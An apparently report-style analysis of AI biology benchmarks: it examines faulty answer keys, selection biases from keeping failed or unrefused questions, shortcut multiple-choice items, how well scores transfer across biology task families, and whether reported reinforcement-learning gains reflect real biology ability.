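*Humanity's Last Exam* offers better evidence of how much faulty questions matter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 2,500 difficult questions from many fields and kept only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, which built LAB-Bench, later checked 321 of the biology and chemistry questions using a literature-search agent and human experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

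FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that experts had spent only a few minutes on each of the original questions and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The gold set should be more accurate, but checking against the literature works best for questions that published papers can settle, so the set may contain too few questions that require a calculation or an original argument.

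*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both the original and corrected versions of questions, a comparison that is missing for BixBench-Verified-50. Experts and models first reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team approved 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143, and labelled 689 as uncertain. The results below cover text-only questions, and "revised" questions are those whose wording or answer changed.

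| Model | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Whole test, before | Whole test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 38.2% |

Scores on the revised questions rose by 30 to 38 points. The choice of questions cannot explain this gain, because the same set was compared before and after revision. Scores on the whole test rose by 8 to 10 points, since most questions did not change. The models ranked in the same order on the whole test, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the revised questions.

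This comparison also has a weakness, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs. If an expert was unsure and accepted the models' answer, scores would rise whether or not the answer was true. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but there is no sign that it favoured them. Its Qwen model gained about as much as Claude Opus 4.5, which had started from the same score.

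The results also allow a rough estimate for BixBench. If accuracy on the 17 revised questions in Phylo's subset had risen by 30 to 40 points, the total score would have risen by 10 to 14 points, but it actually rose by 23 to 37. The corrections may well have had a larger effect on BixBench, because its corrected questions are easier for current models than those in Humanity's Last Exam. But the gap is too large to attribute the whole rise to errors without the missing comparison.

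### Sorting questions by whether people solved them

Anthropic gave each question in BioMysteryBench, its set of puzzles about real biological data, to up to five experts. It labelled the 76 questions that at least one expert answered correctly "human-solvable" and the other 23 "human-difficult".

The rule is generous because one expert's success is enough for a question to count as solvable, even if all the others fail. If each expert solves a question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k experts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as pass@k. With p = 0.3 and five experts, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With p = 0.1, it is still 41%. The label also depends on how many experts try the question, since with only three experts the figure for p = 0.3 falls to 66%.

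A question counts as human-solvable if at least one expert on the panel solved it, so a typical expert might score well below 100% on these questions. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on them over five attempts. This could be far better than a typical expert, but it looks like a shortfall next to the panel, which by definition solved every question. A fairer comparison would use the experts' average success rate per attempt.

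The human-difficult label is uncertain too. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a question, there is a 17% chance that all five will fail, and a sixth might have solved it. A model that solves such a question has done better on it than these five experts, but has not necessarily done something that people cannot do.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.5% on the human-difficult questions. Its average over all 99 questions would be about 65%. A developer could correctly report 77%, 65% or 24% from the same test, depending on which questions it counted.

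The model was also less consistent on the human-difficult questions. Of the human-solvable questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% on at least four of five attempts. For the human-difficult questions, that share fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. Each 44% would match four out of nine solved questions, and if so, moving one question between these categories would change each figure by 11 points. The newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 30% on the human-difficult questions, and Anthropic reports the same loss of consistency for every model it compared.

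Anthropic also checked the questions that nobody solved and removed four faulty ones. It makes sense to look there, because faulty questions tend to go unsolved, but checking this group alone can only raise the score on it. If Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed all four, including them would have lowered its score from 23.5% to 20.0%.

### Keeping the questions that models failed

Benchmark builders often keep a test difficult by removing the questions that current models get right. If one of those models retries the remaining questions, its score on them will usually rise, even if the model has not changed, because some of its wrong answers were partly bad luck. This effect is called regression to the mean.

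Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. It gets 100 right on its first attempt, and the builder keeps the 100 that it got wrong. The model's recorded score on this set is zero, but it will get about 50 right on a second attempt. Someone who compared the two scores might think the model had improved a lot.

Real benchmarks contain a mixture of easy and hard questions, so the effect is usually smaller. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the builder keeps only questions that a model failed on m separate attempts, its expected score on a new attempt is

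1 / (m + 2)

If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it will on average answer 33% of the questions it has failed once correctly on the next attempt, and 14% of those it has failed five times. Testing the model repeatedly before selecting the questions it fails therefore reduces the rise in its score on a retest, because a model rarely fails an easy question five times. Phan and colleagues attribute the low but non-zero scores of the models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam to this kind of random variation between attempts.

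The same problem arises when a developer tests a new model on the questions that its old model failed. If the new model gets 45% of them right, the improvement looks like 45 points. But the old model might get 33% right on a new attempt, which would leave a real improvement of only 12 points. The developer should run both models again after choosing the questions.

Having models attempt the questions again does not remove every bias. Suppose model A knows more about proteins, model B knows more about DNA, and the builder keeps the questions that A failed. Most of these will be about DNA, so B will do better than A however many times both models attempt them. Such a set is unfair to the models used to select it, so evaluators should name those models.

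Keeping only the questions that a model fails also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and a good model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly but never gives the wrong answer in the key. Among every 1,000 questions, the model fails 190 of the 950 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones. If the builder keeps only these 240 questions, 21% of them are faulty. With a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 34%. Ríos similarly links the high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam to the way its builders selected questions. A builder who uses a stronger model as a filter therefore has to check the remaining questions more carefully.

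### Dropping the questions that models refused

Brueckner and colleagues wanted to give all nine models the same tasks, so they dropped the 22 of K-Bench's 200 requests that at least one model had refused. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore provides no information about requests near a developer's safety limits.

The number of dropped requests also depends on how many models take part. If each model independently refused 2% of requests, a test of one model would lose 2% of them, a test of nine 17%, and a test of twenty 33%. Adding one model that refuses many requests could change the set of requests for every model, so scores from before and after would no longer be comparable.

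Dropping refused requests helps the models that refuse most. GPT-5.6 Sol led K-Bench with 8.04 out of 10, ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points. If a model with a score of 8.04 had refused all 22 dropped requests and received zero for each, its average over the full 200 would have been 7.16. That 0.88-point drop is about twice the gap between the two leaders, so how refusals are scored could in principle decide which model comes first. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would need to report how many requests each model refused and how the other models scored on them.

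### Removing questions that models can answer without reading them

Some multiple-choice questions give away their answers. WMDP-Bio is a set of four-option biology questions, designed as a harmless proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%.

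They then showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models still scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guesses would all be right for only about 20. They removed these 405 "shortcut" questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. Without the question text, the models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust set, which is much closer to chance.

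O'Brien and colleagues used both sets to test whether a model knows less about dangerous biology when text about it is removed from the training data. They trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

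The strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full set of questions, but by only 8.5 on the robust ones. The two filtered models also rank in a different order on the two sets, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The drop was largest on the shortcut questions, at 24 points. If models could answer these from clues such as length alone, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. One of the shortcut questions asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses, and only one option correctly describes how these viruses copy their genes. A model could recognise the true statement without seeing the question, but it would need to know some virology. The selection rule therefore removed some real tests of knowledge along with the badly written questions. The robust score is better evidence that a model can use the question,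 but it probably underestimates how much the model knows about the subject.

### What a curator should disclose

A curator should state how many questions the original pool contained, how many they drew at random, how many they deleted, and how many they changed. The deleted questions matter as much as the ones that remain. Zhai and colleagues, for example, published their 689 uncertain questions, with the reason for the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it, so other researchers can check whether the curators set aside faulty questions or merely difficult ones.

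Readers also need to know who chose the questions, whether those people had seen any model's answers, and whether they had a stake in the result. A company can reduce suspicion by setting its rules for deleting questions before it tests its own product and having outside experts apply them. If models helped to choose the questions, the curator should name them, report how many attempts each had, and run the same models again on the final set.

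It is most useful to publish scores on the same questions before and after correction, along with scores on the deleted questions. For a set sorted by difficulty, the equivalent is to publish each expert's success rate and the number of experts who tried each question. When the curator removes questions because models refused them, each model's number of refusals belongs next to its scores.

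## Does success on one kind of biology task predict success on another?

A model that does better than others on one kind of biology task tends to do better on other kinds too, but its score on one kind does not reliably predict its score on another. Among the leading models, even the ranking can change from one kind of task to another.

Scores on one kind of task can predict how models will rank on another without predicting their actual scores. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on protocol questions, and 40%, 30% and 20% on cloning plans. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, but each scores 40 points lower on cloning plans. The protocol scores also don't show which cloning plans each model will get right.

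### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LABBench2 covers many of the same task families as the older LAB-Bench, so comparing the two shows how well scores carry over to harder versions of similar tasks. Laurent and colleagues found that every model scored lower on LABBench2 in every shared family, by 26 to 46 percentage points. Predictions of the new scores based on the old ones would have been far too high.

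Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, but it has no single cause, because every family changed in several ways.

| Family | In LAB-Bench | In LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Choose an option | Write the answer; mostly new questions |
| Figures and tables | Choose an option after seeing the image | Write the answer, usually after finding the paper; all new questions |
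| Databases | Choose an option | Write the answer; more databases and more obscure entries |
| Sequences | Choose an option, with the sequence in the prompt | Produce an answer that a program checks; new kinds of task, some with files |
| Protocols | Choose a fix | Name the error; longer protocols, some as PDFs |
| Cloning | Choose an option about one part of a scenario | Write the whole plan |

Removing the answer options could account for a good part of the drop, since having them raised one agent's BixBench score by about 16 points. The new questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to realism.

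The questions about papers make it possible to separate some of these effects, because Laurent and colleagues took some of those questions from LAB-Bench and reworded them to work without answer options. Running the same models on the original and reworded versions would show the effect of the format. Comparing results on the reworded questions with results on the new ones would show how much harder the new ones are.

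### Finding the figure before reading it

The figure and table questions come closer to a controlled test, because the question stays the same while the model gets less help. GPT-5.2 has the best score in all three figure modes on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain. Its percentages correspond to 67 correct answers out of 101 when it was given the figure alone, 65 when it was given the whole paper, and 43 when it had to find the paper itself. The drop from 67 to 65 could easily be chance, but the drop from 65 to 43 is too large for that.

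The best table scores, 88% with the paper supplied and 70% without it, are 18 points apart but harder to compare because they belong to different models. GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored the 70%, reached at most 82% with the paper supplied, according to Edison Scientific's leaderboard page *TableQA2 (pdf)*. Having to find the paper therefore lowered this model's best score by about 12 points.

It is tempting to predict the score on the combined task from scores on its parts:

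P(correct) = P(finds the paper) × P(correct once it has the paper)

With tools, GPT-5.2 answered 81.5% of the questions about the text of papers in Laurent and colleagues' original tests. It had to find each paper first, so it presumably found at least that share of them. If the papers with figure questions are equally easy to find, it should answer at least 0.815 × 0.644, or 52%, of them. It answered 43%. Chance may explain some of the gap, but Laurent and colleagues also observe that models can now find papers reliably and still struggle to get at the information inside them. For example, a web search may return a paper's text without its figures, a problem that neither a search test nor a figure-reading test would reveal.

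### What an average hides

Each of the 20 templates in LABBench2's sequence family contributes 5% of the family's score, so a model that could not design a working primer would lose only five percentage points, although a laboratory might need primers every week.

All the models did worst on tasks that involve finding or changing a specific part of a longer sequence, such as designing primers or identifying an amino acid (one of the units of a protein). They did better on tasks about the sequence as a whole, such as judging its complexity. Tools helped most with calculations, such as finding the share of G and C letters in a sequence.

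The same tasks were hard for every model, so it is reasonable to expect a new model to do worse on primers than on sequence complexity. This prediction is about task difficulty, so it would hold even if the models ranked in a different order on every task.

How evaluators average the results can also change which model leads. In an earlier copy of Edison Scientific's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro led on sequences with 52.5% and on cloning with 42.9%. In the later copy, which gives mean scores, Claude Opus 4.6 led on both, with 44.2% and 35.7%. Models can receive the sequences for both task families in three ways, so the most likely explanation is that the later scores are averages over all three.

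### Do the same models lead every family?

The next table shows how five models did with tools. The protocol scores come from Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard, where GPT-5.2 is not among the eight best runs.

| Model | Average of all families | Tables, inside the whole paper | Protocol errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9% | 84.0% | 48.4% or lower |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 58.3% | 80.0% | 50.4% |
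| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 88.0% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 88.0% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.1% | 85.0% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest average of the five models but the lowest protocol score. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation is −0.6 between the averages and the protocol scores, and 0.87 between the table and protocol scores. With only five models, both figures could be due to chance.

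Correlations among a few leading models also tend to be low because these models are close in ability. If two tasks have a correlation of r across a wide pool of models, and a smaller group has only a fraction k of the pool's spread on the first task, the expected correlation within the group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. With r = 0.8 and k = 0.3, r′ is only 0.37, so a correlation that is strong across hundreds of models may be of little use to a laboratory choosing among the best three.

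A wide pool of models has the opposite problem, because general progress can make unrelated skills look connected. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks. Over that period, the best score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled. Scores on any two tests with this much improvement will correlate across the pool simply because newer models do better on both.

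### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and developed factor models to describe the pattern. A factor model explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities, called factors. In its usual form,

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is its list of abilities, and e is the part of each score that the abilities do not explain. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability. If there is a single ability, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that each load 0.8 on that ability have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they have nothing else in common.

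One factor often accounts for most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark's loading on it above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and attributed 90% of the variance to the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible.

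These percentages depend heavily on which tests the researchers include. The second of these studies also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, though that figure may be based on as few as five models. *CogBattery* (2026) used narrower tests of memory and thinking and found that the first component explained only 39% of the variance among 54 models.

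Much of this common factor may reflect model size. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component's share fell from 39% to 27%. If so, larger models would do better on cloning and protocols for the same reason they do better on law and arithmetic.

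### Predicting a task that the method has not seen

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead start from the scores that models have already earned. The method reduces these to a few abilities s₁ to s_k and predicts the score on another task as

score ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + … + β_k s_k + α)

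where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The β's say how much each ability matters for the new task, and α reflects how easy the task is. Ruan and colleagues used principal components as the abilities. Three of them explained 96.7% of the variance in seven benchmarks across 77 models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that both approaches leave something out. Principal components treat all the variation in scores as ability, including quirks such as a model's reaction to one benchmark's instructions. Factor models allow for such quirks but ignore size. The structured capabilities model that Kearns proposes combines the two ideas. Size influences each ability, and the abilities influence the scores, with room for error:

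ability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed scores = L × abilities + error

The transformation corrects for guessing and gives the relationship between ability and score an S-shape.

Kearns fitted the statistical models to results from 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. None of the 19 is a biology task. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of language model size. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.93, for two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects, to 0.11, for a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

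An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, a factor model with the S-shaped curve but without size divided the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. The curve seems to have contributed more to splitting the dominant factor than the information about size did.

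Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to work out how abilities related to scores, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error | Hardest task to predict | Easiest task to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 5.88 | 0.08 |
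| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 10.09 | 0.09 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 25.29 | 0.69 |

Scores on other tasks were much better predictors than size alone. The difference between the first two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one puzzle about when a person was free during a day. Error varied much more between tasks than between these two methods. With the structured model, it was about 70 times as large for the hardest task as for the easiest, so the average error is a poor guide to how well the method would predict a particular new task.

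An evaluator could apply either method to biology, but not to a completely new kind of task, because both need other models' scores on that task to learn how it relates to the other tasks. To predict a model's cloning score from its protocol and sequence scores, the evaluator would need many models with results on all three task families. LABBench2's public leaderboard has results for five models on most of its families.

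### Is there a separate biology ability?

A common factor can predict rankings without showing that models have a distinct biology ability. Before psychologists accept that a group of tests measures one particular ability, they check that the tests correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

Suppose two protocol tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, but each also has a correlation of 0.8 with a geography quiz. The protocol tests pass the convergent check but fail the discriminant one. A model's score on one protocol test would predict its rank on the other, but its geography score would predict that rank equally well. The correlations would therefore give no evidence that the protocol tests measure anything more specific than general ability.

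*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measures how closely benchmarks agree in ranking models. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two medical exams agreed at 0.62, and two science tests, one of school science and one of physical common sense, agreed at 0.66. Agreement between the medical and science tests was 0.67. A model's rank on the science tests therefore predicted its rank on a medical exam at least as well as its rank on the other medical exam did.

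*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found that models that did well on one biological image task tended to do well on others, especially those in the same skill group. It tested 18 models on 24 tasks, grouped by skills such as classifying organisms, describing their form and telling individuals apart. The average rank correlation was 0.75 between tasks in the same group and 0.53 between tasks in different groups. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the grouping were arbitrary (p = 0.0005).

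If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that whichever of two models does better on one task also does better on another about 78% of the time when the tasks are in the same group, and 69% of the time when they are in different groups. So success carries over between kinds of biology task, but less well than within one kind. With 18 models, the correlations for individual pairs of tasks are too uncertain to rank. Tasks in the same group may share a question format or a source of images, which would raise their correlation even if they required no shared skill. Because every task involves biological images, the comparison can't show whether the models have a biology ability separate from general skill with images.

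Scores on tasks that people put in the same category are not always especially closely related. *CogBattery* found that correlations within its predefined groups were about the same as those between groups. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), sorting texts into known categories and grouping texts without given categories depended on different factors, although researchers usually treat these tasks as similar.

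For the nomological networks mentioned earlier, Freiesleben recommends checking that two independently built benchmarks of the same task agree. If the results contradict the expected correlations, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

To test whether reasoning about laboratory protocols is a distinct ability, an evaluator could run the same thirty models on two protocol benchmarks, a cloning benchmark and a law exam. If it is distinct, scores on the two protocol benchmarks should correlate most strongly with each other, less with cloning scores, and least with law exam scores. This pattern should also hold after the evaluator controls for general ability. Model size could serve as a measure of general ability, but companies often keep the size of their leading models secret, so the evaluator might have to use an average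 of non-biology scores instead.

### Rankings after the same preparation

Rankings can also differ between tasks because developers prepared their models differently. One company may have trained its model on thousands of protocol questions while another concentrated on programming. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt removed this difference by fine-tuning (further training) every model on the same examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

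| | Without extra training | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between rankings (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs in the same order on two benchmarks | 76% | 88% |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

(The middle row is calculated from τ, assuming no ties.) Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For a test of factual questions without answer options, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one general factor, which increases with the computing power used in training, determines most of a model's potential. If so, much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings would come from unequal preparation.

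A distinct biology ability is harder to find once models have had the same training. Agreement between the two medical exams was then 0.80, about the same as the 0.81 between medical exams and general question-answering tests. A model's lead on a biology benchmark might therefore come from training on similar questions, in which case another model could catch up with the same training.

This result may not apply to current biology models. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes it easier for rankings to agree. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and none tested biology research. The team also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Rankings on those might have agreed less.

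The result is most useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model for a particular job. A biologist who uses a commercial model without fine-tuning it needs to know how well it performs now, and the ordinary ranking on a closely related task is a better guide to that.

### From separate tasks to a whole project

Even accurate scores for every task family would not determine how often a model completes a project that combines them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0% on explaining why experts excluded a study, 61.6% on protocol errors and 45.3% on databases. Suppose a project needs one task of each kind, with the same success rates. If successes are independent, the model completes

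0.900 × 0.616 × 0.453 ≈ 25%

of such projects. If it tends to succeed at all three tasks on the same projects, the figure could be as high as 45%. If its failures fall on different projects, it could be close to zero. The correlations in the earlier studies do not help here, because they describe whether models that are good at one task are good at another. This calculation depends on whether one model's successes occur on the same projects.

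Tests of whole projects avoid the problem. The research institute Ai2 (2026) includes them in AstaBench, its benchmark for scientific agents, and reports that these tests, the hardest category, still distinguish models that can solve individual research tasks from agents that can complete a whole study.

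## Do gains from training on biology data carry over to new tasks?

Training a language model on biology questions usually makes it better at new questions of the same kind. Its scores on other kinds of biology task change much less predictably, and some fall. Several papers nevertheless claim that a model has gained broader biology ability because it improved on a few task families. This claim extrapolates from those tasks to others, and the gains may have a simpler cause, such as the model learning to answer in the required format.

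### Near and far transfer

Transfer is an improvement on tasks that the model did not train on. It is near if the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks and far if they do not. For a model trained on multiple-choice questions about designing primers for human genes, the tests below run from near to far transfer.

| Test | What is new |
|---|---|
| Primers for other human genes | The sequences |
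| Primers for bacterial genes | The biological setting |
| Multiple-choice questions about protocols | The kind of task |
| Writing a complete cloning plan | The kind of task and the form of the answer |

A gain in the first row is evidence that the model has improved at primer questions. Only the last two rows test whether it has improved at other biology work.

FutureHouse's *Aviary* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of near transfer. It reported that trained agents built on small open models beat leading language models and human PhD researchers at much lower cost. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on LAB-Bench's sequence questions and on its questions about papers, then tested it on unreleased questions of the same two types. The results are sound evidence about those types of question. But *Aviary* did not test whether an agent trained on sequence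 questions also got better at reading papers, so it cannot support a claim about biology research in general.

Developers can now train agents on more of LAB-Bench, because Edison Scientific's *aviary.labbench* packages the benchmark's questions about papers, figures and tables as training environments. If a model has been trained in these environments, a good score on new questions of the same types is evidence of near transfer at most.

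### BioAlchemy's reported gain

In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) tested a model on families it had not been trained on. They used language models to write 345,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, from 77,700 research articles. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 150,000 of these questions to produce BioAlchemist-8B.

BioAlchemist-8B was trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question five times, a program scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. For example, if two attempts are right and each right answer earns one point, the average score is 0.4. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.6, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.4.

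Hsu and colleagues tested the model on three LAB-Bench families, on questions about the abstracts of medical papers (PubMedQA), and on the biology questions in GPQA-Diamond. The ± figures are their confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen3-8B | BioAlchemist-8B | Change in points | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (sequences) | 600 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 22.3% ± 0.9 | +13.9 | +83 |
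| ProtocolQA | 108 | 42.7% ± 2.1 | 46.2% ± 1.9 | +3.5 | +4 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 5.8% ± 2.2 | 15.2% ± 4.6 | +9.4 | +3 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 69.0% ± 0.4 | 68.3% ± 0.5 | −0.7 | −7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, biology | 19 | 42.6% ± 1.2 | 62.1% ± 2.4 | +19.5 | +4 |
| Average of the five | | 33.7% ± 0.7 | 42.8% ± 1.1 | +9.1 | |

The abstract reports an improvement of "9.12%", which is the difference in percentage points between the two averages. The relative improvement is 27%.

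The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 19 GPQA-Diamond questions count as much as the 1,000 from PubMedQA. About seven more correct answers, four on GPQA-Diamond and three on cloning, account for 63% of the average gain. If every question had equal weight, the gain would be from 45.3% to 50.2%, nearly all of it from SeqQA.

The intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the choice of questions. A version of the model trained on 50,000 questions scored 57.89% on GPQA-Diamond biology in all ten runs, so its interval is ± 0.00. That score is 11 correct answers out of 19, for which a 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 77%. Even if BioAlchemist-8B gained four of these questions over Qwen3-8B and lost none, the difference could be due to chance, because when two equally good models differ on four questions, all four favour the same model about one time in eight.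 The gains on cloning and ProtocolQA could also be due to chance, but the gain on SeqQA is much too large for that.

### Learning to give an answer

SeqQA is multiple-choice, and Qwen3-8B's 8.4% is worse than guessing. Guessing would score that low only if each question had about twelve options. With five options, it would score 20%, close to BioAlchemist-8B's 22.3%. Training may therefore have made the model give a usable answer more often without teaching it much about sequences.

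The test conditions make it plausible that some of the gain came from learning to finish answers in the required format. Hsu and colleagues limited each response to 4,096 tokens, and their program looked for a single letter between two markers. A response that was cut off before it gave an answer, or that left out the markers, scored zero. Training used the same limit and gave small rewards for correct formatting, so it favoured responses that finished in time. If the original model gave a readable answer to 40% of the questions and the trained model to all of them, and both were guessing among five options, the score would rise from 8% to 20% without any improvement in biology. Hsu and colleagues do not report how many responses lacked a readable answer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

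DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, another model in their comparison, had a similar problem. It got only one of the 19 GPQA-Diamond questions right, while guessing among the four options would get almost five. Hsu and colleagues suggest it may need more computation to reach an answer. The same may be true of Qwen3-8B on sequences.

Other studies have found that models trained to reason learn to attempt more questions without becoming more accurate. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with one trained to reason. The ordinary model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and the reasoning model left 63, but their accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Training can also improve accuracy, which rose from 27.5% to 34.6% on shared questions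 in a larger pair of models from DeepSeek.

Training appears to help more than it did if the original model's score is understated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower scores for the original model than its developer's official figures, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. To check BioAlchemy for this problem, an evaluator could rerun Qwen3-8B with a higher token limit and count the missing answers.

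### Was it the biology data?

Hsu and colleagues also compared their BioAlchemy questions with biology questions from three other training datasets. With reinforcement learning, a model trained on 50,000 BioAlchemy questions averaged 40.4%, and one trained on 29,000 questions from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Science-v1 averaged 39.2%. The BioAlchemy model's lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where it got about two more questions right. Without that benchmark, the Nemotron model leads by 37.0% to 36.0%. The other two datasets were suitable only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. Models trained on them averaged 33.5% and 36.3%, and a model trained the same way on BioAlchemy questions averaged 36.2%. The training method therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of biology questions.

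All four datasets are about biology, so the comparison cannot show whether mathematics or history questions would have helped as much.

Hsu and colleagues also do not report checking whether their training questions overlap with the benchmarks. Overlap seems most likely for PubMedQA, because its questions and the training questions both come from research papers, but the PubMedQA score fell slightly. Overlap is less likely to explain the gain on SeqQA, which asks about particular sequences. However, the set has only 19 questions, so a few leaked answers would be enough to produce the whole gain.

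### Holding out whole families

A clearer test is to train a model on one family of questions and measure how its scores change on the others. In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) built eight families of drug discovery questions, with more than 300,000 questions in total. They trained seven copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a different family, and tested every copy on all eight. The table shows changes in percentage points from the original model, calculated from their published scores.

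| Training family | Same family | Average of the seven others | Others that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes affected by blocking a drug's target | +24.0 | +4.1 | 5 / 2 |
| Genes more active in one part of a tumour | +6.5 | +1.3 | 5 / 2 |
| Gene signatures across cancers | +10.2 | +0.8 | 5 / 2 |
| Pathways affected by a drug | +14.3 | +0.6 | 4 / 3 |
| Which site on a protein suits a drug better | +17.0 | −0.2 | 3 / 3 |
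| Whether a protein is a good drug target | +16.5 | −2.7 | 4 / 3 |
| Tumour compared with healthy tissue | +7.2 | −2.9 | 3 / 4 |

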